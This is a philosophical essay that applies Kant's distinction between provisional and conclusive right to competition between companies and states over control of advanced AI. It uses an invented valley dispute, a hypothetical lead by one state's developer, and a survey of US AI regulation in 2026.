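# Kant's provisional right and the interim control of advanced AI

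## Kant's distinction between provisional and conclusive right

Provisional right, a concept from legal and political philosophy, is the status of a claim to something, such as a field, made where no public authority exists to confirm it but in anticipation of one. Immanuel Kant contrasted it with conclusive right, the status the same claim has once it stands under public law, in *The Science of Right* (1797), the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*. Scholars now usually call the work the Doctrine of Right. The title *The Science of Right* comes from W. Hastie's old English translation, which also uses "provisory" for provisional and "peremptory" for conclusive.

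Kant held that people can have property before there is law, but only provisionally, until a public authority confirms it. If law created all property, the first legislators would have had none to protect. But it is hard to see why people who already fully owned things should accept a state that taxes those things and settles disputes over them. Kant's position avoids both problems. Companies and states competing for control of advanced AI may be in a similar position to people who hold property before there is law, depending on what exactly Kant's concepts mean.

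### Innate right and acquired right

Kant's concept of right covers only people's outward dealings with one another. Whether a merchant profits from a sale or a neighbour means well is irrelevant. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a rule that holds for all. Kant argues that every right also carries an authority to use force, because a wrong hinders somebody's freedom and force that removes the hindrance is consistent with freedom. A question about who has a right to a thing is therefore also a question about who may force whom to leave it alone.

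Kant holds that each person has exactly one innate right, the right to freedom, which he defines as independence from another's compelling choice, so far as that independence is compatible with everyone else's. People have this right without doing anything to acquire it. It includes a principle of equality that is important to the later argument. Under this principle, nobody can bind another person to more than that person could bind them to in return. Someone who denies an alleged debt can appeal to this innate freedom.

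All other rights are acquired, meaning that they exist only because of some act, such as taking possession of a thing or making a contract. Kant lists three kinds of object a person can acquire: a physical thing, another person's performance of a promised action, and another person's standing in relation to oneself. His examples of the third are a spouse, a child and a domestic servant. Most of his argument concerns physical things, mainly land.

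### The apple, and why usable things must be ownable

In §4, Kant uses the example of an apple to distinguish physically holding a thing from having it as one's own. Anyone who wrenches an apple from a man's hand wrongs his person, since innate right already forbids pulling at people's hands, whatever they are holding. Kant argues that the man may call the apple his only if he can say that he still possesses it after putting it down, wherever it lies, so that a stranger who eats it an hour later also wrongs him. The same applies to the ground on which he lies down to rest. Dragging him off it would injure him in any case, but whether somebody else may camp there after he leaves depends on whether the ground was his. A promise can likewise give someone a right before he holds anything. A buyer with a right to delivery next month has a claim on the seller's conduct today.

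A bystander can observe physical possession, but possession in law is a relation between people, in which everyone else has a duty to leave the thing alone. Kant remarks in §11 that a man alone on the earth could own nothing, because nobody would have a duty to him. He also sees that possession in law needs its own argument. The ban on wrenching an apple from its owner's hand follows from the idea of freedom, but the ban on eating an apple its owner has left on a wall does not, because it gives everybody a duty beyond respect for the owner's body.

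In §2, Kant postulates that any usable object must be capable of belonging to somebody. If right forbade anyone to have certain things that people had the power to use, freedom would deprive itself of means of acting, even though people could use those means without infringing anybody's freedom. Principles of right concern only the form of people's dealings, not the objects involved, so they provide no basis for prohibiting a whole class of usable objects. An absolute prohibition would therefore set freedom against itself, so reason must treat every usable object as possibly mine or yours.

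In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book *Force and Freedom*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2009) argues that the first person to take a thing does not need to get everyone else's consent beforehand. If consent were required, each person's use of things would depend on what all the others happened to want, and the postulate rules out that dependence on other people's choice.

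The postulate does not settle who has what, how much of it they have, or by what act they acquire it. Kant calls it a permissive law, one that allows, under stated conditions, an act that would otherwise be wrong. The act allowed here is putting everyone else under a new duty simply by being the first to take something.

### Why a claim needs a united will

In §8 Kant argues that a person who calls a thing his own declares, by word or deed, that everyone else must keep off it, a duty nobody had before his declaration. That duty has to come from a general rule about what belongs to people, and the same rule requires him to keep off what belongs to others. Nobody therefore has to leave another person's things alone unless that person gives an assurance of doing the same.

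A single claimant can neither give everyone this assurance nor make the rule binding on everyone. Innate right binds all people without anyone having chosen it, but which farmer owns a particular field depends on the accident of who arrived when. If the farmer's choice alone created everyone's duty, everyone would be subject to that choice, which innate right excludes. In §14 Kant extends the point to the joint will of two people and to any other particular will. If ten families agree to honour one another's fences, they do not bind an eleventh family that arrives the next spring, because it has not agreed.

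Kant argues that only a will that includes everybody can bind everybody. This will must also have power, because a rule that nobody enforces gives people no assurance that others will follow it. Kant calls living under a common, public and powerful lawgiver the civil condition, and he concludes that external things can be mine or yours only in that condition. He adds that someone whose possession others dispute may compel them to enter the civil condition with him.

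Kant contrasts the state of nature with the civil condition, but expressly allows that it may contain society of some kind. People in a state of nature can trade, marry and keep their word for generations. They lack only someone with the authority to settle their disputes. As Ripstein points out, their arrangements resemble the international order as Kant conceives it, in which each state may withdraw from an alliance it comes to think dangerous.

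### Possession that anticipates law

Kant argues in §9 that a civil constitution secures what already belongs to each person rather than assigning it. Because a guarantee presupposes something to guarantee, it must be possible to have things before the state exists, in some form that the state can later take up. Taken alone, §8's claim that nothing external can be mine or yours outside a civil condition seems to imply that anything people took before the state existed is equally open to everyone, so that a new state would have to distribute everything from scratch.

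Kant therefore defines possession as provisionally rightful when it is held in expectation of a civil condition and in preparation for it, and as conclusive when it is held within an actual civil condition. In the meantime, the provisional holder has, in Hastie's translation, "physical possession with a presumption of right" in its favour. This presumption rests on a law that does not yet exist. A holder who rejected the idea of any such law would reject the only possible source of his claim's authority, which is why the definition includes preparation as well as possession.

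Kant then compares this holder with people who want to push him out and who refuse to enter a civil condition. Even if everyone else in the neighbourhood resolves that he must go, their will is still one-sided because it does not include his. They have as little authority to deny him the field as he has to assert that it is his. The holder's one advantage is that his position is compatible with setting up a civil condition and theirs is not, and on that ground he may rightfully resist them.

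In §15, Kant insists that provisional acquisition is real acquisition. His interpreters disagree about how far it binds others, and *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature* (Slenzok and Trzcionka, 2025) calls provisional ownership a logical impossibility.

### Three defects, and two settlers in a valley

Ripstein reads Kant as holding that even decent people need the civil condition, for three separate reasons, each a defect in the state of nature. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, the best-known earlier theorists of the state of nature, had stressed human failings such as partiality and limited knowledge. The defects Ripstein describes would remain among people without such failings, because they lie in the concept of an acquired right.

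An invented dispute shows how provisional and conclusive right work. Ruth and Karl settle in an empty valley with no government. Ruth clears a field and stakes its four corners. Karl settles higher up, beside a meadow. Both are honest and dislike quarrelling.

The problem with unilateral choice appears as soon as Ruth stakes out her field. Karl may not shove her aside while she stands in it, but she also expects him to stay out when she leaves for the winter. In §10, Kant divides acquisition into taking control of a thing, giving a sign that one means to keep it for oneself, and an act of the general will that obliges everyone to respect the taking. Ruth can do the first two herself, but she can't supply the third, and without it she hasn't changed what Karl owes her. Leaving him plenty of good land, as Locke's theory of property requires, would not solve this problem. Karl objects that another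 person's decision has given him a duty, and he could object even if the duty left him no worse off.

The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people unilaterally impose duties on one another all the time, as when they register a patent, occupy a public tennis court for an hour, or buy the rare stamp for which others were saving. Ripstein replies that most of these examples rely on public authority. A patent needs a patent office, and an inventor could not forbid the rest of the world to copy an invention by registering it with a private person. The stamp needs no such office, but its sale creates no new duty, since collectors already had to keep their hands off it when the last owner had it. The reply is persuasive, and the patent is the most important example because the inventor's act does change what everyone else may do. The remedy for unilateral choice is a legislature that gives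 everybody the same power to acquire things by the same acts. Ruth would still take something without asking Karl, but she would be using a power that everyone, including Karl, had conferred on her.

Even if Ruth and Karl agree entirely that the field is hers and the meadow is his, they still lack assurance. If Karl keeps off the field with no guarantee that Ruth will keep off the meadow, he leaves his holdings open to her purposes, and Kant holds that people have a duty not to make themselves mere means for others. Hobbes made a similar-sounding point, that it is foolish to perform one's side of a bargain first. Ripstein explains that Hobbes's point was about prudence, whereas Kant's would hold even if Ruth were perfectly trustworthy. Karl may well guess that she is, and may leave her field alone out of friendship, but nobody can force him to risk his meadow on that guess. The remedy is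 an executive that makes anyone who takes or damages a thing restore it or pay for it, so that the owner's right survives the violation and the violator can expect to gain nothing.

The final defect, indeterminate application, remains even if the valley has a law of acquisition and a constable to enforce it. Suppose the law requires both control and a sign. Ruth's corner stakes enclose a strip of scrub that she never cleared. She considers the strip hers because she marked it, while Karl considers it unowned because she never took control of it. Both accept the law and apply it in good faith. Ripstein's example of this defect is neighbours who disagree about a boundary. A more detailed law might settle the dispute over the scrub, but someone would have to apply that law too, and the same problem would arise in the next unforeseen case. Neither settler has to defer to the other's judgement,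 so the remedy is a court. Its ruling may be mistaken, but it is final because the court has authority to decide for everybody.

Ripstein holds that the remedies work only together. If Ruth and Karl have a legislature and a court but no enforcement, they still have no assurance. A constable and a judge without a legislature merely impose their own choices. Without a court, the scrub stays in dispute. By this standard, a new authority could do much good without putting the parties in a civil condition.

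Ruth's right to her own person, by contrast, rests on no act of hers, and she cannot leave her person behind as she leaves a field. Ripstein therefore holds that this innate right is never provisional, even without a government. It is still insecure without one. If each settler sincerely takes the other for the attacker, no one has the authority to decide which of them was acting in self-defense, and whoever is injured has no enforceable claim to damages. But the right holds without anyone's confirmation, and a person with a provisional claim to a thing must respect that right from the start.

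### The question about advanced AI

The controller of an advanced AI system is the company, state or coalition that in fact decides how to train it, how to use it and with whom to share it. Suppose that one controller gets well ahead of its rivals in a competition that no common authority governs. Its position is somewhat like Ruth's. It has the system in its power, other people have to live with a decision in which they had no part, and no one has the authority over all of them to rule on it. Could such control be provisionally rightful, and what would that permit the controller to do in the meantime? To answer, we need an account of how strong provisional right is, and then we need to check four conditions: the competitors must really be in a state of nature towards one another; control of AI must be something that can be acquired; the way the controller gained it must not invalidate the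 claim; and the controller must be ready to submit to a public authority.

The application of provisional right to AI is largely inferred from Kant's text, and it seems to be new. In October 2026, three web searches and one search of a preprint archive found no one who had applied provisional right to control of AI, but they did not cover specialist philosophy databases, which may contain an earlier attempt. There is other writing on Kant and AI, including a collected volume, *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Kim and Schönecker. In one of the articles found, Nath argues that machines cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense. Another, *Between Duty and Discipline* (2026), measures the European Union's regulation of AI against Kantian duty and concludes that restoring human autonomy requires democratically legitimate and inclusive decisions as well as technical compliance.

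The most closely related paper, *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026), draws mainly on theories other than Kant's. It sets out necessary conditions for authority, including legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, where the governor's abilities far exceed those of the governed. In that paper the superintelligent system itself holds the authority, whereas provisional right, if it applies at all, would belong to the people and institutions that control the system.

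Each test will use the following invented case. A developer in state A is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, in state B. A's government can direct the developer. No other state has a comparable system. In month 4 of this lead, B and 40 other states propose a joint authority with power to inspect and to rule.

Because A's government can direct the developer, the controller may be the government, or the government and the developer together, even if the developer's staff make every daily decision. Nobody offers A a body to which it could take a dispute until month 4. The 41 governments that then make the offer are not everyone, so on the reasoning of §9 their number alone gives them no more authority over A than A's lead gives it over them. Their offer may still count against A if it means that their position, and no longer A's, accords with a civil condition.

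## How far a provisional claim binds other people

The 41 governments that propose a joint authority in month 4 could object to A's control in two ways. They could complain that A wronged them merely by claiming the system as its own. Or they could accept that A is free to make the claim but deny that the claim puts them under any duty. Kant's interpreters disagree about both points, so how we should judge a controller of advanced AI depends partly on which interpretation of provisional right is correct.

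In Ruth and Karl's valley, whether Ruth wrongs Karl by staking out a field and treating it as hers is a separate question from whether Karl wrongs Ruth by planting it while she is away for the winter. A passenger who hurries to the last free seat on a train, for example, wrongs nobody, but other passengers may hurry to it too. And the police may stop a neighbour from throwing out a squatter by force, even though the squatter had no right to move in.

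Ruth's permission to defend the field also doesn't establish that her claim binds Karl. Kant sometimes describes people in a state of nature as fighting with right on both sides, one attacking and the other resisting. If provisional right amounted only to that, Ruth and Karl would each be permitted to fight over the field, and neither would have a duty to stop.

### The competing readings

The legal scholars B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka hold that Ruth does nothing wrong and that Karl must keep off. Critics call this reading Lockean because Locke also thought that people could own land before there was a government, but the label exaggerates the resemblance. Locke's farmer acquires a field by working on it, whereas Byrd and Hruschka trace Karl's duty to the united will, which they think has authority as an idea of reason even before there is a legislature. Hanish (2019) calls Byrd's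 position a natural rights reading. He places Ripstein, Jeremy Waldron and Alan Brudner towards the opposite extreme, where in his view they make Kant look almost like a legal positivist, someone who thinks that rights come from the laws of an actual state.

Critics also use the name Rousseauian for the view that Ruth's claim to the field wrongs Karl and puts him under no duty. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that mere possession becomes property only under a general will. They attribute the view to Ripstein and to Varden (2024), who herself speaks of libertarian and liberal republican interpretations. Varden stresses that Kant pairs the innate right to freedom with a duty of rightful honour, the duty to assert one's worth as a human being in relation to others. She argues that every principle in a Kantian theory of justice must be consistent with both. It is hard to see how Karl would be asserting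 his worth as Ruth's equal if he gave up the use of a field only because she told him to.

Ripstein fits the label less well. He plainly denies that one person can bind another by her own choice. But he also argues that the first person to take a thing needs nobody's prior consent, which would be an odd claim if taking it wronged everyone else.

On the philosopher Reinhard Brandt's reading, Ruth's claim wrongs Karl, but a permissive law tolerates the wrong for a time, and until that time ends Karl has to respect what she has taken. Katrin Flikschuh and Lea Ypi have defended versions of this reading.

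Hasan (2017), in *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, classifies the positions differently. Weak provisionality is the view that people in a state of nature can make rightful claims to property and lack only the institutions that would make those claims secure. Strong provisionality is the view that such claims wrong others. Hasan rejects both in favour of anticipatory provisionality, on which Ruth wrongs nobody, but her claim anticipates a condition in which individuals can no longer decide by themselves who has the authority to make claims like hers. He is much less sure that Karl has a duty. He asks how anyone could wrong Ruth by attacking her holding when no binding claim to it exists yet, and he finds no satisfactory answer in Kant.

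Stone and Hasan (2022), in *What Is Provisional Right?*, go further and deny that provisional right is a special kind of right. They think the term marks what is imperfect about an action when public authorisation is missing. On their account, Kant explains the moral basis of public law step by step, separating having something from acquiring it, and provisional right is a device in that explanation. A teacher might similarly draw an arch without its keystone to show what the keystone does, without suggesting that the arch would stand. Critics take Stone and Hasan to mean that Ruth does no wrong and that Karl has no duty.

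On a more recent reading, which may be called the conditional reading, Karl's duty depends on his own conduct. Ruth does no wrong in claiming the field if she is ready to let a public authority decide any dispute about it. Karl must keep off the field only if he refuses to let such an authority decide.

| Reading | Does the claimant wrong others? | Must others keep off? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean | No | Yes, all of them |
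| Rousseauian | Yes | No |
| Tolerated wrong | Yes, but a permissive law tolerates it | Yes, for the time being |
| Anticipatory | No | Doubtful |
| Mark of imperfection | No | No |
| Conditional | No, if ready to submit to a public authority | Yes, if they refuse to submit to one |

### What Kant wrote about the duty

Kant comes closest to stating a duty in §16, at 6:267 (volume and page of the German Academy edition). He says that people who have no civil condition yet, but who act with a view to one, have a duty to follow the principle of external acquisition. He infers that one person's will can oblige everyone to recognise an act of taking possession as valid, even though the act is unilateral. This is hard to reconcile with any reading on which Karl owes Ruth nothing.

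On the same page, however, Kant says that the law determining whose land is whose can come only from a united will, and therefore exists only in a civil condition. Varden and Ripstein can argue from this that if there is no united will before there is a state, nothing in the valley could make Ruth's stakes binding on Karl.

The two statements are consistent if Kant means two things by a united will. One is the will that an actual state expresses in its laws. The other is an idea of reason, the thought of what everyone together would have to will. Kant sometimes contrasts the two explicitly. The distinction also makes sense of his definition in §9, which says that provisional possession can rest only on a law of a common will. The definition concerns people who have no state, so it would refer to nothing if the only common will were a state's.

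But the idea of a united will has very little content. It includes the principle that usable things must be ownable, and it probably favours a first taker over someone who cannot claim in good faith to have been first. It does not settle the dispute over the scrub, so any claim Ruth makes in the meantime has to give way to what an actual legislature and court decide.

At 6:257 in §9, Kant calls possession rightful "comparatively" when the holder is ready for a civil condition and his opponents refuse one. He uses the word here to rank the holder above his opponents, though provisional possession is also worse than conclusive possession. Kant says that the holder's possession temporarily justifies him in excluding them, and he gives them no matching right to push in. Since Kant allows force only against something that wrongfully hinders freedom, the opponents must be doing wrong if the holder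 may force them out.

Kant also describes the provisional holder as having physical possession. A past act of taking, together with some continuing control, is probably enough for this. Kant says that people in a state of nature may occupy land as far as they can defend it, and Ruth can defend a field without touching every part of it. If her claim lasted only while she stood on the field, it would add nothing to her innate right. *What is provisional possession?* (2025) argues that the pure concept of possession helps a claim progress from this physical beginning towards a title grounded in reason, because the concept abstracts from empirical conditions. A controller of advanced AI would need possession to extend beyond physical contact in some such way, because nobody holds a trained AI system in the hand.

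In a preparatory draft (23:228), Kant explains why interfering with a provisional holder is a wrong. He writes that someone who disturbs the holder wrongs him but does not infringe his property, because the holder has no property yet. The wrong is hindering the holder from taking the first step towards establishing property rights. Kant never published the draft, so the book would take precedence if the two conflicted, but the draft agrees with §6, where he says that interfering with the first occupant's use of a piece of land injures him.

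Hasan's doubts suggest another reading of these passages. Perhaps Karl's offence is only that he obstructs the creation of a public order, in which case he wrongs everyone equally and Ruth has no special complaint. But Kant writes in the draft that the disturber wrongs the holder. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on relations between states, he also says that a neighbour who stays in a lawless condition injures me simply by being near me. If Karl already commits that general wrong by staying outside the law, he seems to commit a further one when he digs up Ruth's field. Only Ruth loses the chance that a later court will confirm her claim to it. Similarly, Kant holds that a state does wrong by starting an offensive war, and a further wrong if it fights with forbidden means.

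The strongest evidence that provisional claims create no duty is at 6:307, in §42. Kant says that nobody has to refrain from encroaching on what another person possesses if that person gives no equal assurance in return. He adds that people who intend to remain in lawless freedom do one another no wrong when they feud, although they do wrong in the highest degree by wanting to remain in it. Kant limits this to people who intend to stay in a state of nature. If it applied to everyone in a state of nature, it would contradict §16. Ruth lives in a state of nature because the valley has no government, but if she would gladly take the dispute to a judge, she does not intend to stay in one.

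Her readiness also gives Karl an assurance that she will not use force against him unless she has first invited him to have the dispute decided and he has declined. Karl can fairly reply that this assurance is weak, because he cannot read her mind and no constable will hold her to her word. His objection has no complete answer, and the weakness of the assurance is one reason why Ruth's right is only provisional. Still, she is asking him to accept only what she accepts herself.

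Kant's conclusion in §8, that external things can be mine or yours only in a civil condition, is harder to read as applying only to people who want to stay outside the law, because he seems to be describing anyone who declares that a thing is his. One argument for that reading is that he calls the claim he criticises in §8 an *Anmaßung*, a pretension, and uses the same word in §9 for the claims of people who refuse to enter a civil condition. A single repeated word is weak evidence, but the order of the sections is better evidence. Kant introduces provisional possession in §9, immediately after concluding that a unilateral will cannot bind everyone, so he presumably thought the two were consistent.

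### Whether the claim needs an excuse

Even if Karl has a duty, Ruth may have wronged him by creating it. Kant says in §16 that the first taker has the favour of a permissive law, and scholars disagree about what such a law does.

Brandt thinks the permissive law provisionally permits something that is still prohibited as such. The people who create legal institutions have to use force before any law authorises it, and in some sense even contrary to right. While they do so, the permissive law prevents others from enforcing their own rightful claims against them. So Ruth wrongs Karl when she fences the field, but he cannot yet enforce his claim against her, because without acts like hers there would never be any law of property.

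Hruschka thinks that Kant changed his mind about permissive laws between 1795 and 1797. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* a permissive law makes an exception to a prohibition, but in the Doctrine of Right, according to Hruschka, it confers a power. The law of wills confers a similar power. Signing a sheet of paper in front of two witnesses is harmless, and the law lets a person decide who gets a house by doing it. Likewise, there was never anything wrong with putting four stakes in the ground, and the permissive law makes that act change what Karl may do.

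Brecher (2025), in *Kant on Permissive Law*, rejects both accounts. He argues that for Kant a permissive law is a prohibition that already includes the conditions under which it does not apply. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant complains about statutes that forbid something outright and then append exceptions as cases happen to come up. He wants legislators to put the conditions into the prohibition itself. An act that meets those conditions is then allowed, so there is nothing to excuse.

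In Kant's own example, states may no longer acquire other states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A state that has already done so must restore the other's freedom, but it may delay, though not for ever, if acting too early would defeat the purpose. Brecher infers that other nations may not force it to act at once, and that it may rightfully resist if they try. A permission for one party can in this way lead to a duty for others. On Kant's general principle, it is wrong to hinder an act that accords with right, so others must not interfere with a party that keeps to the conditions of its permission.

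Brecher points out that Alexander Baumgarten and Gottfried Achenwall, whose textbooks Kant used, held that a law is permissive because it lets one person act and orders everybody else not to interfere. In Kant's version, the prohibition and the permission apply to the same person, and everybody else's duty follows from this. This difference matters in practice because, on Kant's version, other people's duty lasts only as long as the holder meets the conditions.

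Brecher's argument against Hruschka relies partly on two German words at 6:223. Kant says there that if permissive laws exist, the authorisation they give would *nicht allemal* concern a morally indifferent act. Hruschka translates the phrase as "not always", which allows for permissive laws about some indifferent acts. Brecher translates it as "not in any case", which fits better with the reason Kant then gives, that an indifferent act needs no special law because no law restricts it. Restricting other people's use of things one isn't holding is also unlikely to be an indifferent act, since the innate right to freedom would otherwise forbid it.

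Brecher argues against Brandt that reason would contradict itself if the same law both forbade an act and allowed people to commit it. Brandt might reply that legislators often tolerate what they condemn. He could also cite Vigilantius's notes on Kant's lectures of 1793 and 1794, where Kant says that a permissive law lets might come before right when people found a state. But Kant allows force there only to establish a legal condition, which he thinks people have a duty to establish, and he expressly denies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that permissive laws make exceptions to the rule of right. Brecher's reading is the most convincing of the three, although the historian Brian Tierney doubts that permissive laws fit into Kant's system at all.

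According to Brecher, §16 requires that the taking conform to the idea of the general will, that it happen in a state of nature, and that the taker be willing not to resist the founding of a state. If Ruth meets these conditions, she does not wrong Karl. The choice between Brandt and Brecher could affect what a controller owes later. If its claim was a tolerated wrong, as on Brandt's reading, the controller might still owe the excluded parties something once a court could hear them. On Brecher's reading, it would owe them nothing merely for having made the claim, but if it broke the conditions, it could no longer argue that its conduct was necessary to bring law about.

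### Why refusing adjudication matters

The conditional reading explains how Ruth can bind Karl without subjecting him to her choice. She tells him to keep off unless he will let someone with authority over both of them decide. Karl can end his duty to defer to her at any time by agreeing to adjudication, and if he won't agree, he is the one insisting that his own judgement should prevail. This may be what Kant means at 6:250, where he says that claiming a thing provisionally is an act of a private will but is not unilateral.

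The Lockean reading has no similar explanation. Suppose Ruth and Karl accept the same natural law of acquisition, disagree about whether it gives her the scrub, and have a judge available. Ruth refuses to go before the judge and drives Karl off. On a standard Lockean theory, her refusal makes no difference, and Karl has to stay away if the law does give her the scrub. Kant would object that she is enforcing her own interpretation of the law against someone with equal standing to interpret it. Even if she is right about the scrub, she has no authority to decide the matter for Karl.

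Kant can establish the duty to leave the state of nature without saying anything about provisional claims, so people would still have a pressing reason to leave even if such claims bind them. Those who choose to stay outside the law can rely only on their private views of what belongs to whom, which bind nobody else. If everyone did this, nobody could own anything. Kant's postulate that usable things must be ownable rules this out, so the choice violates duty. This argument concerns people who refuse law, and it leaves open how strong a claim is when the person making it accepts law.

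This also weakens one of the criticisms made by Slenzok and Trzcionka, who call provisional ownership a logical impossibility. They infer that property rights cannot generate a duty to submit to a state, so a Kantian would have to derive the duty directly from the right to freedom, and they doubt that this can succeed either. But the argument just given starts from the possibility of ownership in general and does not assume that anyone already owns anything provisionally. The charge of impossibility would be serious if Kant were saying that Ruth both owns and does not own the field. In the draft, however, he denies that she has property and says only that people who disturb her wrong her.

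The conditional reading has a gap, however. If Ruth and Karl are both willing to go to court, neither may exclude the other by force, and Kant does not say who may use the field until the court sits. This hardly matters if there is a judge in the next village, but it matters much more if the parties first need a year to create the court.

### What rivals owe the developer

Suppose that control of an AI system is something A can acquire, and that A gained it in an acceptable way. In month 2, B's intelligence service considers breaking into the developer's network and copying the system's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. If agents instead raided a data centre and injured the developer's staff, they would violate the staff's innate right, whatever the status of A's claim. Hanish explores a more radical position, on which the innate right to freedom in a state of nature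 itself becomes part of provisional private right. Even this protection might then be less firm. But for most interpreters the weights are the harder case, because B can copy them without touching anyone.

The duty is also narrow. Karl's duty to keep off Ruth's field would not stop him from farming elsewhere, and a duty to leave A's system alone would not require B to stop building its own.

On the Lockean reading, B must leave the weights alone in month 2, and also in month 4 even if A rejects the proposed authority, because a Lockean owner does not lose a right by refusing to join a state. On the Rousseauian reading, A wrongs B by declaring the system off limits, and B owes A no duty to stay out. Both states still have a duty to leave their lawless condition, and a theft that prolonged it would be wrong for that reason.

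If Brandt is right, B must tolerate A's claim for now, even though the claim wrongs B, because law can only come about through such acts. That excuse would be weaker if A used its lead to delay law. As critics understand Stone and Hasan, A does no wrong by claiming the system, and B owes A nothing in return. Hasan's earlier article gives more grounds for condemning the theft, since B may be obstructing the creation of a public order, but every other state would have the same complaint as A.

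On the conditional reading, what B owes changes between month 2 and month 4. In month 2, if A has offered to have their differences settled publicly and B has refused, B must leave the weights alone and A may use force to protect them. If A has made no such offer, it is not yet entitled to that protection. In month 4, B and 40 other states declare themselves willing to submit to an authority. If they mean it and the authority could really decide, they no longer have the duty that falls on those who refuse. If A rejects their offer, A becomes the party that refuses and can no longer use provisional right to justify excluding them. If A accepts, neither side may force the other out, and Kant has no rule for who controls the system while they set up the authority. A state outside this group that rejected adjudication altogether would still have to leave A's system alone, as long as A remained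 ready to submit.

The conditional reading has the best support. It fits the duty Kant asserts in §16 and the draft in which he explains how someone can wrong a holder who owns nothing yet. It also accounts for his statement in §42 that some people in a state of nature do each other no wrong, which the Lockean reading has trouble explaining. And if Brecher is right about permissive law, A's claim needs no excuse as long as A meets the conditions. The Rousseauian reading is still the most natural way to take §8 by itself, and anyone who gives that section priority will conclude that B never owed A anything. But a controller that wanted to keep its claim while refusing every public authority would need the Lockean reading. Kant rules that out in §16, where he says that the favour of the permissive law extends only until others are willing to establish a civil condition.

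## Whether competition over advanced AI takes place without law

A developer that can take its rival to court does not need provisional right. A controller that claims an advanced AI system provisionally must therefore show that no public authority governs both it and the parties it wants to exclude. Whether such an authority exists may depend on which competitors are involved. Two developers in one country share a legislature and courts, but their government shares neither with foreign governments.

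### Three levels of law

In §43 Kant divides public law into three levels. The right of a state covers people within one country, the right of nations covers dealings between states, and cosmopolitan right covers people and foreign states that can affect each other across borders. People who set up a state leave the state of nature only on the first level. Kant also warns that a lack of law on any one level undermines the other two, which must eventually collapse.

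He describes the second level in §54. States are by nature in a lawless condition towards one another, and he calls this a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because strength decides disputes. He proposes a league in which states protect one another against attack from outside. The league would have no sovereign power over its members, and any of them could leave. In §61 he adds that whatever states acquire is theirs only provisionally until a universal union of states exists. He doubts that anyone could govern a union so large, so he treats lasting peace as something states can approach but not reach.

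Kant says something similar about private property in §15, where acquisition remains provisional until the original contract extends to the whole human race. But a baker and a customer who covets the baker's oven share a court, so the baker's title is conclusive between them. It is provisional only in relation to people and states outside that court's authority. Without this qualification, the first test would be useless, because the lack of a world state would make the baker's ownership provisional even against the customer, and any company could claim the same status for anything it had.

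The state of nature is therefore a matter of degree. People can leave it at one level and remain in it at another, and the institutions at any level can be more or less complete. Kant thinks that even a very imperfect state binds its people, so they don't fall back into the state of nature whenever their legislature neglects something.

For each relation, we should ask whether anyone has the authority to settle, for both sides, who may control an advanced AI system and on what terms. Kant sorts relations by level, not by subject, so asking about one subject extends his view. The extension is useful because parties in different countries often share a court for some purposes but not others. A German firm can sue an American one over an unpaid invoice, but the judge cannot decide which of their countries should lead in AI.

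### Two developers in one country

If one American developer steals another's model weights, the victim can sue, and a court can order the thief to stop using them and pay damages. The law already covers this case, so provisional right isn't needed to explain why the theft was wrong.

Much less law governs how carefully the two companies must build their systems. In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and individual states were filling the gap. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. They must report critical safety incidents, normally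 within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, implements the Act, and the attorney general has set up a unit for AI enforcement. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

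California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 15 days to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of compliance.

These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. A specific federal power to make them stop has only been proposed. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

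The federal government has relied mainly on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, and it sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

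The accord therefore commits only six companies, and each company's own board makes the final decision on whether it has complied. Google can learn from the accord that OpenAI has hired an auditor, but not whether OpenAI is withholding anything.

American AI developers compete under law, even though almost nothing requires any of them to slow down, because Congress has authority over all of them even when it leaves them free to compete. In a state of nature, people have no common authority that could make and enforce rules for them. Two drivers on a road without a speed limit are under such an authority, since the council could impose a limit tomorrow and a court could punish whoever broke it.

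The argument over which laws should apply does not change this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a presidential order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. A developer may not know for years which rules it will have to follow, but Congress and the courts can settle the question with a decision that binds everyone concerned, including those who lose.

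### A developer and its own government

A developer has even less ground for claiming that no law governs its relations with its own government, which can investigate it, tax it and take it to court. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. A White House task force is also considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies.

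A government may still lack the power to enforce its authority. Officials cannot enforce much if they don't know what is happening inside a company. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for technology, told reporters in November that developers sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

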